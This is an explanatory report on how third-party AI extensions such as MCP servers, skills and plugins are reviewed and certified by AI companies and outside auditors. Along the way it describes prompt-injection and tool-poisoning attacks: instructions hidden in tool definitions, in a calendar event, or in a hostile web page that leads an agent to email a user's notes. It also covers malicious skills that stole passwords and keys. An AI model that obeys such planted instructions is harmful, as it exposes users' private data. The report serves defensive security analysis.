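# Certifying third-party tools and plugins for AI systems

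## What AI extensions are, and what certifying one means

An AI extension is software or written instructions that an outside party supplies to give an AI assistant new abilities. A language model on its own only produces text. With extensions, an assistant can search a company's files, put an event in a calendar or transfer money. People usually call an assistant an agent when it carries out several such steps by itself. Software companies write extensions so that their products work with AI systems, hobbyists write them for their own use and then share them, and criminals occasionally write them to steal passwords. Many extensions handle private data and act with the user's permissions, so someone has to decide who should check them, what a check can establish and how long its result stays valid. Microsoft has dealt with a similar problem for decades by testing and signing the drivers that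 other companies write for Windows.

### Tools, connectors, plugins and skills

The basic unit of an AI extension is the tool, a function that an AI system can call. For example, a company that runs a notes app might offer three tools so that customers can reach their notes through an AI assistant: `search` finds notes that contain given words, `create_note` adds a note, and `archive_note` moves an old note out of the main list. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts tools by their direct effect. Under that scheme, `search` is a perception tool because it only reads, while the other two are action tools because they change something outside the model.

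With a common standard, the notes company doesn't have to write a separate integration for every assistant on the market. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude assistant, introduced one such standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. It defines how an AI application discovers and calls tools offered by an outside program, called an MCP server. Stein describes MCP as the dominant open protocol for agent tools. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) team released the current version in July, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits.

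"Connector" is the everyday name for an MCP server that a user adds through the settings of an AI product. Anthropic runs a Connectors Directory of servers that it has reviewed. A skill is simpler. It is a folder containing a file of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference documents, that an agent loads to learn how to do a task, such as turning meeting notes into minutes in the house style. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *@SKILLS*, explain that an installed skill's short description is in the model's prompt in every session, while the rest loads only when the skill is used. "Plugin" has no settled meaning. Yin and colleagues found that a plugin contains skills in one agent, is a separate category from skills in another, and is one of seven types of extension in a third, so anyone who approves "a plugin" has to specify what it contains.

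### One call from start to finish

Suppose that a user has added the notes connector and types: "Find my notes about the roof repair and archive last year's."

Before the model deals with this request, the AI application sends the notes server a `tools/list` message, and the server returns a definition for each of its three tools. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition contains a name, a description in ordinary language, a formal account of the inputs, and optional extras such as labels about the tool's behaviour. The application puts these definitions into the model's context, the text that the model works from. The model never sees the server's code. It chooses among tools by reading their descriptions, so the quality of a description can change what an agent does, as Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) note in *MCP-Eco*.

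The model now produces a structured request that names `search` and supplies the words "roof repair". The application passes it to the server in a `tools/call` message. The server runs the search in the company's database and returns the matching notes as text, which the application adds to the model's context. The model reads them, picks out last year's, and requests `archive_note` for each one. The application should then show the user what is about to happen. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call. Once the server has confirmed the changes, the model writes a reply to the user.

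By this point, outside text has entered the model's context twice, in the tool definitions and in the search results. Language models follow instructions they find in text, and they cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from someone else's. In tool poisoning, the publisher, or someone who has tampered with the publisher's text, exploits this by hiding instructions to the model in a definition or result, where the user is unlikely to look.

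The behaviour labels do not solve the problem, because the publisher writes them too. The four labels indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. `search` would carry the read-only label. `archive_note` is less clear, since archiving is destructive only if the user cannot get the note back, and the notes company makes that judgement. The company could also lie. In a March post on these labels, the Model Context Protocol (2026) team gave the example of a server that is labelled read-only but deletes the user's files. The specification therefore requires applications to distrust the labels unless they come from a "trusted server". Each application decides which servers to trust, and according to the same post, most trust a server simply because the user installed it. Certification,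 if it worked, could give applications a better reason to trust a server.

### Why it matters where the code runs

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now maintains the standard, MCP began with a single application talking to a server on the same machine. Such a local server is a program that the AI application starts. Canale and Soulis (2026) stress in *Detecting Shadow AI* that it runs with the user's own permissions, so a local notes server can open anything the user can. The previous version of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) warned that tools "represent arbitrary code execution". But a local server is also a file, so a reviewer can read it, sign it, and compute a hash (a short fingerprint of its contents) that will reveal any later change. For *Ads for Agents*, a census of advertising in MCP servers, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026)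 fetched the latest release of 122,656 local packages, checked each against the hash in its package registry, and read the code without running it.

A remote server runs on the publisher's machines. The user's computer is safer because no foreign program runs on it, but the user's notes travel to the publisher's service. The code that handles them stays there too, so a reviewer sees only the server's responses to the requests they happened to send. Pouryousef and colleagues found 332,130 remote addresses, of which 101,363 would list their tools to anyone who connected and 159,724 required a login. Even on the open servers, the team called only tools that looked safe to try, which left 39.3% of the total as candidates. An outsider cannot responsibly test a tool like `archive_note` on a live service without an account made for the purpose. Even with such an account, a reviewer could see a different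 list of tools from a customer, because the specification allows the list to vary with the caller's credentials.

Many extensions are partly local and partly remote. A local package may simply forward every request to the publisher's service, in which case a reviewer learns little from inspecting the file. Of the 52 local packages in which Pouryousef and colleagues confirmed advertising, 22 only passed on affiliate links from a remote service that the researchers could not examine. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which researchers fixed the exact versions of 16 local servers and compared their answers over 22 days. Although the files had not changed, four tools gave shifting answers because of the services behind them. For one of these, a recommendation tool for Amazon's cloud, the measured difference grew from 0.10 to 0.54.

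Remote-only servers, which are harder to inspect than local packages, may be becoming more common. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found that they rose from 42.6% to 49.7% of entries in the official MCP registry between July and August 2026, overtaking servers that exist only as local packages. Afsar declines to call two readings 39 days apart a trend.

### How many extensions there are

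Researchers count different things, so no single number describes the ecosystem. Stein collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers between November 2024 and February 2026 and estimated their use from download figures. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Over that period, action tools' share of usage rose from 27% to 65%, so a larger share of what agents do through MCP now has consequences outside the chat.

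Newer counts are much larger. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, October 2026) reports 368,754 listings from 17 marketplaces. These represent 124,267 distinct projects, so the average project is listed about three times. Tang and colleagues extracted 1,328,233 tools from the source code, 7.5 times Stein's total. Much of that gap must come from the method, since they drew on more marketplaces and read definitions directly from code in seven programming languages, so it can't be read as growth over eight months. They also put 85% of tools outside software development, while Stein put one third there. Stein sorted tools by occupational task, and Tang and colleagues sorted them by the operation the tool performs, so neither share can be taken as a fact about the ecosystem until someone reconciles the two schemes.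 The November census of remote servers by Pouryousef and colleagues used a different method and found a similar total, about 1.18 million tools on 98,542 servers.

The official registry is smaller but growing fast. Afsar counted 16,548 servers on 14 July and 24,135 on 22 August, a net gain of about 195 a day. If each entry took one working day to review, keeping up with new entries would take about 270 full-time reviewers, not counting updates. Many entries do not work, though. Of 400 local packages that Afsar chose at random and tried to start, 37.5% never ran and another 13.3% required credentials. Of the 2,766 tools on the servers that did run, 58.8% had no behaviour labels.

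Skills have multiplied as well. Yin and colleagues found 56,804 public skills in July 2026. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites two crawls of one marketplace, with 15,082 listings in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later, although differences between the crawls may explain part of the increase.

### Five ways an approved extension can do harm

The publisher may be malicious from the start. In February 2026 attackers used fake productivity skills on ClawHub, a public skill registry, to spread programs that steal passwords and keys. *SkillGate* (2026) counts 1,184 malicious packages in this campaign, known as ClawHavoc, while *SKILLLITE* (2026) reports over 800. Both put the share at roughly a fifth of the registry's listings, but that is the rate in one registry under attack. A broader survey, also described in *SKILLLITE*, confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, though such a survey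 counts only the skills whose bad behaviour the researchers observed.

An impostor can publish a server under an honest publisher's name, such as the notes company's, because the specification does not guarantee that server names are unique. It advises applications not to rely on names to tell servers apart. Tang and colleagues found 18 tools from different servers that send email through Gmail, with names such as `send_gmail_message` and `gmail_send_email`, some from organisations and some from individuals. Nothing suggests that any of the 18 is a fake, but the names don't help a user choose between them.

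Honest publishers also make mistakes. If the notes company forgets to require a login on its remote server, anyone who finds the address can read its customers' notes. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from the official registry and flagged this flaw in 9.57% of them. A hand check of a sample confirmed about seven in ten of these alerts. The July 2026 audit in *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 running servers over the internet and also found some whose tools anyone could call without a credential.

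A tool that was sound when it was approved can change later. Kraishan found 370 servers that had moved their remote address to another host while keeping the same name in the registry, and MCP does not notify users who installed a server before such a move. Some of those publishers had no doubt just switched hosting companies, but an innocent move looks the same as a hijacking in the registry data alone.

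The hardest case for a reviewer is an attack in which none of the tools is bad. The March post by the Model Context Protocol team describes a demonstration in which an attacker planted instructions in a calendar event. The agent had one tool for reading the calendar and another for running code, and together they let the attacker take data out. The notes connector could be used in a similar attack. If the user also has tools that read web pages and send email, a hostile page could contain instructions to run `search` and email the results, and all three tools would be working as their definitions describe.

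### The parts of a certificate

In the strict sense, certification is a named body's statement that a defined thing met published criteria, with an agreed way to recheck the thing or withdraw the statement. Looser uses of the word usually omit one or more of these parts.

The object is the thing the statement covers, and "the notes connector" is too vague a description of it. For a local server, the object can be one file, which a hash identifies exactly. For a remote server, the certificate can name the publisher, the address and the three tool definitions, but it cannot identify the exact code behind them. The choice of object also determines which of the five harms the certificate could catch. A certificate for a single connector does not cover whatever the user combines it with. When tools are combined, according to the Model Context Protocol team, the risk profile belongs to the session.

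Criteria need to be specific enough that an extension could fail them. A tester can check "`search` must not alter any note" but not "the connector must be safe". Anthropic's directory requires every tool to carry a read-only or destructive label. A reviewer can easily see whether the label is there, but checking whether it is true takes an experiment, such as archiving some notes in a test account and then trying to get them back. The certifier bases its decision on evidence, which might be source code, test results, a test account (Anthropic asks for one when a server needs a login) or just a form in which the publisher vouches for itself. A certificate based on testing can deserve much more trust than one based on such a form, even if their criteria are identical.

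The certifier's name has to be public so that others can judge its competence and interests. An AI company that certifies extensions for its own product, for example, wants a large catalogue as well as a safe one. A good certification mark lets users find out what was certified, against which criteria and when. Short labels such as "Verified", which some platforms attach to listings, leave out most of this information.

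Later checks can take the form of an expiry date, repeated tests, or a rule that every new version must be examined again. For a remote server, comparing today's tool definitions with the approved ones would reveal a rewritten description but not a change in the code behind it. Withdrawal works only if it reaches the systems that relied on the approval. Removing the notes connector from a directory stops new users from finding it, but people who have already connected it stay exposed unless their AI application checks the directory again and cuts the connection.

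Four other procedures often go by the name of certification, or stand in for it:

| Procedure | What it covers | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | An entry in a directory | That the entry exists and, in some directories, that a reviewer accepted it | Often the criteria, the evidence and the date |
| Code signing | One file | Who signed the file, and that nobody has altered it since | What the file does |
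| Scanning | Code or text at one moment | That it matches, or fails to match, known warning patterns | Whether an alert is a real fault, and what the patterns miss |
| Company-wide audit | An organisation's security practices | How the publisher manages access, staff and incidents | How any particular tool behaves |

Listings range from open registries, where anyone can publish (as Kraishan notes), to curated directories with published policies. A certifier would normally approve any applicant who passed, but a curated directory may not. Meeting Anthropic's standards does not guarantee a place in its directory, according to its help page, so an extension's absence is not evidence of a fault.

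Signing is exact, but a valid signature doesn't show that a program is safe. A thief can sign a password-stealing program as easily as the notes company can sign its connector, and for a remote server there is no file on the user's side to sign. Scanning provides evidence, but Kraishan treats a scanner's output as a sign of risk rather than a final judgment. He checked 294 of his own scanner's alerts by hand and found 56% of them correct. The share of correct alerts ranged from 93% for the simplest type of fault to 17% for one that depends on how a program uses its inputs.

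A company-wide audit is the easiest of the four to misread because it has published criteria, an outside examiner and a final report, but it examines the publisher's organisation rather than the extension. The notes company could receive a clean report in the same week that a programmer's mistake made `archive_note` delete notes permanently.

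## How AI companies review extensions for their own directories

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic each run a directory of extensions that users can add to an AI assistant, and each company decides for itself what to admit. Microsoft's directory is for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software. OpenAI's is for ChatGPT and Codex, its agent for programmers, and Anthropic's is for the Claude products. All three follow a similar process, in which the publisher identifies itself and describes its extension, software checks the submission, a person may test it, and the company lists the extension. The companies differ in how much they do at each stage and in whether a person looks at every extension. They also change their rules often. Microsoft described its process in February 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were still revising theirs in November.

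### Who may apply

Suppose the company behind the notes connector applies to all three directories. Microsoft has the strictest entry rule. It accepts submissions only from verified publishers, which are organisations that have passed business verification in Partner Center, Microsoft's portal for outside firms, and that own or control the address where the server runs. The notes company would qualify. An independent developer who had written a connector for the same notes service would have to partner with the notes company or complete verification before applying.

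OpenAI's directory lists plugins, which are packages of MCP connections, skills or both. Individuals and businesses can both publish there. Under OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, publishers must verify the personal or business name they want the directory to show, and OpenAI rejects plugins that use an unverified name. Publishers must also prove that they control the server's domain, which they do by posting a code from OpenAI at a set address on that domain, according to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*.

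An impostor would struggle to get past both checks, since he would have to pass as the notes company and post the code on its website. He could still verify his own business with a similar name. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid impersonation and copycat designs, and OpenAI won't approve plugins that mainly act as unofficial connectors to another firm's service, but those rules only help if someone notices the resemblance.

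In 2026, Anthropic twice changed who could submit extensions to its directory. In April, any organisation could apply, whatever its plan. By July, *Submitting to the Connectors Directory* required publishers of remote servers to have a Team or Enterprise subscription. In November, Anthropic was accepting submissions from anyone on a paid plan. A listing is free, and Anthropic requires no negotiated agreement and offers no faster track for favoured partners, so small publishers face few obstacles.

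Extensions also face few identity checks. Anthropic does not ask for technical proof that a publisher controls its server's domain, and says that only the open MCP registry requires it. Such proof shows who runs a server, but not how well the server works. For example, the servers that Kraishan flagged for missing logins all came from that registry.

Anthropic requires developers to verify that they own or control every address their software connects to, but in the submission portal they mostly do this by picking an answer: the underlying service is their own, a partner's that they use with permission, or a third party's that they don't control. The check is firmer for plugins, which Anthropic reads from the code-hosting site GitHub. Anthropic checks through GitHub whether the submitter's account can change the repository (the project's store of code). This stops a stranger from submitting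 the notes company's repository, but not from copying the code into a new one.

### What the publisher hands over

None of the three companies lists a remote server's source code in its submission requirements. The notes company would describe what its server does without submitting the code.

For Microsoft, the company would package the server as a connector for Power Platform, Microsoft's set of tools for building business apps. This is because Microsoft certifies MCP servers through the programme it already ran for those connectors. The package contains a machine-readable definition of every tool, the login settings, and an introduction that later serves as the public documentation. The company must also supply credentials so that reviewers can try each tool. It may add the results of its own evaluations, which Microsoft doesn't require but says can speed up the review significantly.

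OpenAI takes submissions as a compressed folder containing the listing text, any skills and the server's address. For a plugin with an MCP server, OpenAI also wants a demonstration account with sample data, a video walkthrough and exactly eight test cases. For each of the five positive cases, the publisher writes a prompt, names the tools the assistant should call and states the expected result. The three negative cases cover requests the plugin should not carry out. OpenAI's example is an imaginary notes plugin. In one positive case the user asks for notes about a launch, and in another the user asks about a project that has no notes, where the correct answer is that there are none. In the negative cases, the user asks the plugin to transfer $100, delete all their notes, or show notes from a workspace they can't open.

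The publisher chooses its own test cases, so a dishonest one would pick cases its tool could pass. Eight cases also can't reveal what a tool does without being asked, such as copying every search to another company. The cases still help a reviewer because they replace the publisher's vague claims with specific ones that can turn out false.

Anthropic relies more on developers' declarations. Its connector portal has ten steps, most of which collect details such as the server's address, the listing text and how users log in. In the later steps, Anthropic asks whether the connector handles personal health data or sponsored content and has developers confirm that they have run every tool themselves. They must also make seven acknowledgements of its policies, on subjects such as prompt injection (planting instructions in text that the model reads) and the collection of conversation data. In July,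 Anthropic also used the portal to ask for a test account, with instructions detailed enough for a reviewer to get in. By November, it was telling developers to keep credentials out of the portal. A reviewer now emails to ask for access if the connector reaches the more thorough of Anthropic's two levels of review.

Local servers and skills are submitted by a different route, which lets the platform see their code. Anthropic's directory used to list local servers separately as desktop extensions, but developers must now put them inside a plugin, as they do with skills. Because a plugin comes from a repository, Anthropic can scan its files. Developers may keep the repository private during review but must make it public before the listing goes live, so anyone can then read the code. In OpenAI's system, publishers upload a folder that includes the bundled skills, while a remote server's code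 stays on the publisher's machines.

### What software checks

Microsoft first runs automated checks, mostly on paperwork, to confirm that the definitions are well formed, the descriptive details are complete, the package is intact, and the submission meets baseline policies. The publisher has to fix any blocking problem before a person reviews the server.

OpenAI's software connects to the server and asks for its tools, just as an AI application would. OpenAI stores the names, descriptions, input and output formats and behaviour labels that come back, and this stored copy goes to review. OpenAI scans skills separately, and says these scans cover safety and security and can take up to two hours. OpenAI's *Plugin submission errors* separates errors, which block a submission, from warnings, which the developer should read but may leave unresolved. After publication, OpenAI scans the server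 again every day.

For an Anthropic connector, the automated scan is often the entire review. Anthropic scans each submitted server for compliance with its policy and by default then lists it under the label Community. Software can easily enforce some of the criteria, such as the limit of 64 characters on a tool's name or the presence of a behaviour label. It can also search the tool definitions for signs of tool poisoning. Anthropic rejects a description if it

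- tells Claude to call software that the user didn't request,
- interferes with Claude's use of other tools,
- sends Claude to an outside source for instructions on how to behave,
- hides or encodes instructions, or
- promotes products.

These rules cover the text in a tool's definition but not the results of a call. If someone shares a note that contains hidden instructions, `search` will return that note even if the notes company's descriptions follow all the rules.

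Other criteria cover behavior that an outside scan can't observe. Anthropic, for example, forbids connectors to collect more conversation data than a tool needs. The scan can detect that `search` has a suspiciously broad input, such as the whole conversation, but not what the notes company does with the queries it receives.

A security scan can examine more of a plugin than of a remote server. Anthropic validates every new plugin version against the directory's rules and runs a security scan over it. The version then passes, fails, or waits for a human reviewer. If a version fails the security scan, the portal may show the category of the problem, such as sending data to an undisclosed destination, which is much easier to find in code than by calling a remote server. Organisations can also scan the skills and plugins their own members upload. If that scan returns a warning, Anthropic leaves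 the item usable but adds a caution banner.

### What people check

Microsoft describes the most thorough human review of the three. A reviewer calls every tool with the test credentials and compares its behaviour with the documentation. For the notes connector, this would mean archiving a note and checking that it goes where the documentation says it should. The review also covers security, compliance, and whether the server records enough of its activity to trace a problem afterwards. The publisher must give the server no more access than it needs.

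Microsoft does a further evaluation of servers that have AI-driven behaviour or tools that act on user data, which includes the notes connector because of `archive_note`. It tests the server on normal, edge-case and adversarial scenarios to see whether it behaves safely and handles permissions properly. Microsoft doesn't give examples, but an edge case might be an empty search, and an adversarial scenario might be a note that tells the assistant to archive everything. The publisher must correct any unsafe behaviour before Microsoft approves the server. Microsoft's description of the process doesn't include the number of scenarios or a pass mark, so an outsider can't tell how hard the test is. But neither of the other companies describes adversarial testing of a remote server as a regular part of its review.

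OpenAI's review team uses the publisher's demonstration account and test cases. It is less clear how often a person is involved, because OpenAI says only that it "may perform automated scans or manual reviews". Its list of common reasons for rejection includes reviewers being unable to log in, test cases giving the wrong result, behaviour labels that don't match what the tools do, and tools returning kinds of personal data that the privacy policy doesn't mention. This last problem often involves data that nobody meant to share. If `search` returned each note together with an internal account number and a log entry, OpenAI would expect the notes company to remove those fields or, if a tool needed them, to disclose them. Reviewers can check this well because they can see the data that comes back to ChatGPT, but they can't see the data that stays on the publisher's servers.

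Anthropic may escalate connector listings that are "highly useful to Claude users" to Verified review, a closer review in which reviewers run a functional test of each tool. Anthropic uses software to identify these listings, and developers can't apply for Verified review. Some other submissions also get a human review, but Anthropic doesn't explain which.

Choosing extensions for in-depth review by their usefulness makes sense because reviewers' time is scarce and a fault in a popular extension hurts more users. Anthropic counts over a million installs for each of its two most popular plugins. But usefulness is a poor guide to risk. A connector that reads a small firm's email can do that firm great harm without ever being popular enough to attract a reviewer, and an attacker with one target wouldn't need a popular connector. Community connectors can also reach people who weren't looking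 for them, because Claude can suggest any entry in the directory during a chat. The main safeguard at that point is a reminder, shown before the user connects, that Anthropic hasn't reviewed the connector in depth.

Plugins get more human attention by default. After a version passes its checks, the developer requests publication and an Anthropic reviewer publishes it, although Anthropic can let some developers' later versions go live automatically. This is easier because there are fewer plugins. Anthropic's *Add new capabilities to Claude* listed 539 in June 2026.

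### How behaviour labels turn into permissions

The directories require behaviour labels, but publishers write the labels themselves. Anthropic lets Claude run a tool labelled read-only without asking the user each time, but Claude must always ask for confirmation before running one labelled destructive. If the notes company labelled `archive_note` as read-only, by mistake or on purpose, Claude could archive a user's notes without asking.

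| Label | OpenAI's rule | Anthropic's rule | In the notes connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | True for tools that look up or compute something and change nothing | True for read-only tools | `search` |
| `destructiveHint` | True for writes that may delete, overwrite, cancel or do something irreversible | True for tools that modify or delete data | `archive_note`, though OpenAI's pages disagree |
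| `openWorldHint` | True for tools that deal with the public internet or open-ended outside parties | Not one of the labels that Anthropic insists on | None of the three, since all stay inside a private account |

The hard case is still `archive_note`. Under OpenAI's review requirements, a tool is destructive if its outcome can't be reversed, so an archive from which the user can restore notes would not count. Under OpenAI's guidelines, only tools that purely add something may be labeled non-destructive, so `archive_note` would count as destructive even if the user can undo it. Anthropic's rule also suggests the destructive label, because archiving modifies data. Read literally, however, that rule might also cover `create_note`, which OpenAI would treat as a harmless addition. A publisher that wants to satisfy everyone will probably choose the more cautious label, though its users will then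 see more confirmation requests.

OpenAI does not allow the read-only label on tools that, for example, send messages, start jobs or write logs. Taken literally, this rule would exclude a version of `search` that records each query, as many ordinary services do.

OpenAI used to ask for a written justification for every label. Its guidelines say this is no longer necessary, but its review requirements still describe what a justification should contain. Either way, an explanation cannot override the label. If the server marks a tool as one that makes changes, calling it "functionally read-only" on the form has no effect.

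A label is only meaningful if the tool does one kind of thing. If the notes company merged its three functions into a single tool called `notes_action`, with an input that selects the function, no label would be right for all three. Anthropic therefore rejects any tool that mixes reading and writing, even if the description explains which operations are safe. OpenAI has a similar rule against general-purpose tools that can run operations the publisher hasn't listed separately for review. These rules help users as well as reviewers, since a person who sees a request to run `archive_note` has a fair idea of what they are agreeing to.

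Publishers often omit labels. In April Anthropic reported that missing labels accounted for 30% of rejections, more than any other cause. Software can detect a missing label instantly, which is an argument for automating the first round of checks. We can't tell from this figure how many labels were present but wrong, or how many of those the reviewers caught.

### What a listing tells the user

Microsoft shows the publisher's name and the certification status beside a certified server, while OpenAI shows the publisher's verified name. OpenAI's submission rules describe no grades of review, but it features only selected plugins on the directory's main pages, choosing those with strong practical value and satisfied users. People find the rest by searching for the name or following a link. A prominent place in the directory therefore indicates popularity and quality, but a user could easily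 mistake it for a sign of safety.

Anthropic uses three labels for connectors. Custom means the user added the connector and Anthropic hasn't reviewed it. Community means Anthropic screened it before listing. Verified means Anthropic tested the tools for quality and compatibility and found that the connector met its policy at the time of review. Anthropic adds that this "isn't a security audit or a guarantee of how the connector will perform".

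That caveat is recent. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Connector verification* defined Verified as meaning that the company had reviewed a connector for "quality and security". By November, Anthropic had replaced security with compatibility in that definition. The wording alone doesn't show whether the review changed or Anthropic corrected a description that had promised too much. Users who learned what the checkmark meant in June have no particular reason to look it up again.

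Anthropic doesn't regard the Verified label as a security audit, but it now uses the label to decide which connectors get extra abilities. In June it wrote that a listing "does not change what the connector can do". That is still true of a connector's tools, since listing is optional and anyone who has the connector's address can add it as a custom connector with the same tools. But some connectors, known as MCP Apps, also display an interactive interface inside the chat, and Anthropic now gives them embedded websites and their own entry points only if they are Verified. A connector that uses a different address for each customer must be Verified before it can go into the directory.

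Even a precise label applies to only one server at one address. Anthropic lets a publisher list a connector with safe defaults and give business customers a separate address with elevated permissions. The notes company could list a version that only searches notes and privately offer another that can delete them. Claude would treat the private version as Custom, but an employee who had seen the checkmark beside the company's name in the directory might well assume it covered both.

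Anthropic uses "Verified" differently for plugins and connectors. A plugin has the "Anthropic Verified" badge, which Anthropic says indicates an additional review for quality and safety, while "Verified" on a connector refers to quality, compatibility and compliance with the directory's policy.

A company can change its server's tools at any time, but a reviewer must approve any edit to its description in the directory before the edit takes effect. Anthropic also requires a new review before a published server can change its name.

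### What the directories refuse to list

AI companies exclude some kinds of extensions without review because they are too risky or too awkward for the platform. Anthropic excludes software that transfers money or other financial assets, unless the company has given written permission. It also excludes advertising and most tools that generate images, video or audio. OpenAI bars advertisements and money transfers too, and it allows plugins to sell only physical goods.

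OpenAI bans plugins from collecting or processing payment-card data, protected health information, government identity numbers or passwords. Anthropic's directory policy has no equivalent ban, but it requires developers to handle sensitive data responsibly and follow the law. Anthropic also asks in its portal whether a connector handles personal health data.

An outright ban is easier to apply than a standard of good conduct. A reviewer can usually see that a tool transfers money, but deciding whether it does so safely would take extensive testing. Bans also shut out honest publishers, including banks that might make very careful connectors, though these publishers can still offer their servers outside the directory, where the platform doesn't review them.

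### Extensions that skip the directory

For extensions outside their directories, the companies rely on controls that operate while the extension is in use. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), written for business customers, states that the company "does not vet or certify MCP custom apps". OpenAI still screens prompts, blocks known malicious domains, checks actions that write data, and moderates tool calls. In business workspaces, only an owner or administrator can add such an app, and each employee must connect their own account before using it.

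Administrators can also limit the inputs a tool accepts. In OpenAI's example, an email tool may send messages only to addresses at approved domains. This would help against attacks that combine legitimate tools, such as the hostile web page that gets a user's notes emailed to a stranger. But an administrator has to set the limit, and someone using ChatGPT at home doesn't have an administrator. Even within a company, the protection is incomplete, because the controls on custom connectors in ChatGPT don't directly govern Codex when programmers run it from the command line or in their code editor.

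### Who checks what, and what the companies decline to promise

| Route into a directory | Identity | Code | Behaviour | Data handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, certified server | Microsoft verifies the business and requires control of the server's address | The publisher keeps it | Reviewers call every tool, and add adversarial tests if tools act on user data | Reviewers assess compliance and permissions |
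| OpenAI, plugin with a remote server | OpenAI verifies the person or business, and the domain | Software scans skills, and the publisher keeps the server's code | Reviewers use the publisher's eight test cases | Reviewers compare returned data with the privacy policy |
| Anthropic, Verified connector | The publisher gives its company details, without proof of domain | The publisher keeps it | Reviewers test every tool | The publisher answers questions and links a privacy policy |
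| Anthropic, Community connector | As for Verified | The publisher keeps it | Software scans for compliance with policy | As for Verified |
| Anthropic, plugin | Anthropic confirms that the submitter can change the repository | Software scans every version, and reviewers read those it holds back | The same scan covers this, from the files | The publisher answers questions, and the scan can catch undisclosed destinations |

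Microsoft makes the largest claim for its review, which it calls certification and says is meant to ensure that outside services are "secure, reliable, and compliant". It makes publishers responsible for maintaining those standards once their servers are live. Microsoft says it continuously monitors certified servers for security issues and policy violations, but says only that it "might take corrective action" if it finds any.

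OpenAI presents its guidelines as minimum standards and forbids publishers from implying that it has endorsed their plugins. OpenAI may remove a plugin at any time, for any reason and without notice. It doesn't promise any particular review time.

Anthropic is the most explicit about its limits. It tells users that it doesn't run third-party servers or control how they handle data, and advises them to connect only to developers they trust, regardless of how a connector is labeled. Its plugin directory has a warning that community plugins may install other, unverified software that could be malicious. In its terms for developers, Anthropic reserves the right to test or remove any listing but accepts no obligation to monitor one. Under those terms, the notes company must indemnify Anthropic if a user brings a claim over the notes connector.

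## Independent audits and security standards that reach AI extensions

Because the platforms promise so little, a business that wants to connect its staff's assistants to the notes service will probably ask the notes company for evidence from an outside auditor. Many software companies already have several such documents. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, found that a page by Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, listed only a SOC 2 report in July but by late August also listed AIUC-1, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

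Suppose the notes company holds a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, both genuine and current. Probably no one outside the company has tested `archive_note`, because auditors for both schemes examine the company's practices rather than its individual tools. A customer who sees the two logos on its website might assume otherwise. Of the six schemes below, only the draft MCP Server Security Standard is written specifically for MCP servers.

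| Scheme | What it covers | Who checks | How long the result lasts | Is the notes connector in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | A service company's controls | A licensed accounting firm | No fixed expiry, though customers usually expect a new report each year | Only if the company includes it in the system it describes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | A certification body | Three years, with yearly audits | Perhaps not, since the connector may contain no AI |
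| AIUC-1 | A named AI agent product | An auditor that AIUC has approved, with AIUC running the technical tests | 12 months, with new tests every three months | No, but a certified agent may use it |
| Cloud Application Security Assessment | An app that reads sensitive data from Google accounts | An authorised laboratory | One year | Only if it handles such data |
| STAR for AI | An organisation's management of AI, with extra criteria from the Cloud Security Alliance | Outside auditors, for the ISO/IEC 42001 part | Three years, for the ISO/IEC 42001 part | As for ISO/IEC 42001 |
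| MCP Server Security Standard | An MCP server | The publisher itself, except at the top level | No certificate yet | Yes |

### SOC 2 and the controls inside a company

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on how a service company protects its systems and its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria. Every examination covers security, and the company can add other subjects, such as confidentiality or privacy. In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the company's controls were suitably designed on a given date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period of months.

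The notes company begins by describing the system that the audit will cover. If it wrote that description around its web and phone apps before it offered an MCP server, the connector could be missing.

A business built around MCP can have an audit report that doesn't cover MCP servers. In an April 2026 overview for State of AI, consultant Brandon Sneider gives the example of MintMCP, which has a Type II report for its gateway, a checkpoint through which a company's assistants reach many MCP servers. An audit of a gateway doesn't establish how the servers behind it behave, which tool definitions they offer, or what happens when those definitions change.

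If the connector is in scope, the auditor will mostly sample records to test the controls around it. To check how the notes company manages software changes, for example, the auditor might pick 25 changes from the past six months and look for a test result and a manager's approval for each. One of the 25 could be the change that made `archive_note` delete notes permanently. If the records for that change were complete, the auditor would have no reason to object, because the control being tested is the approval process.

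Some of the criteria predate agents but still matter for them. Companies must be able to trace privileged actions to an accountable person, and Sneider reports that auditors now see a serious gap when an agent acts through a shared account. If every customer's assistant reached the notes through one shared account, the company's log would record that the connector had archived a note but not on whose behalf. Closing this gap would help the company investigate an incident but wouldn't prevent one.

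Auditors can't assume that an older report covered AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers*, which accompany the industry body's list of security controls for AI, tell auditors to obtain a company's SOC 2 and similar reports and check whether their scope included AI-specific risks. They also tell auditors to look for records of attack tests by independent specialists and to confirm that the application's controls are independently audited at least every 12 months. A customer could ask the notes company the same questions.

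### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management of AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation governs the AI it builds or uses. The certification audit has two stages. According to State of AI, the auditor spends one or two days reviewing documents, then three to nine days or more checking whether the system works in practice. The same overview uses a consulting firm's estimates to put the first-year cost for a company with 200 to 500 employees at $180,000 to $320,000, which many small publishers could not afford.

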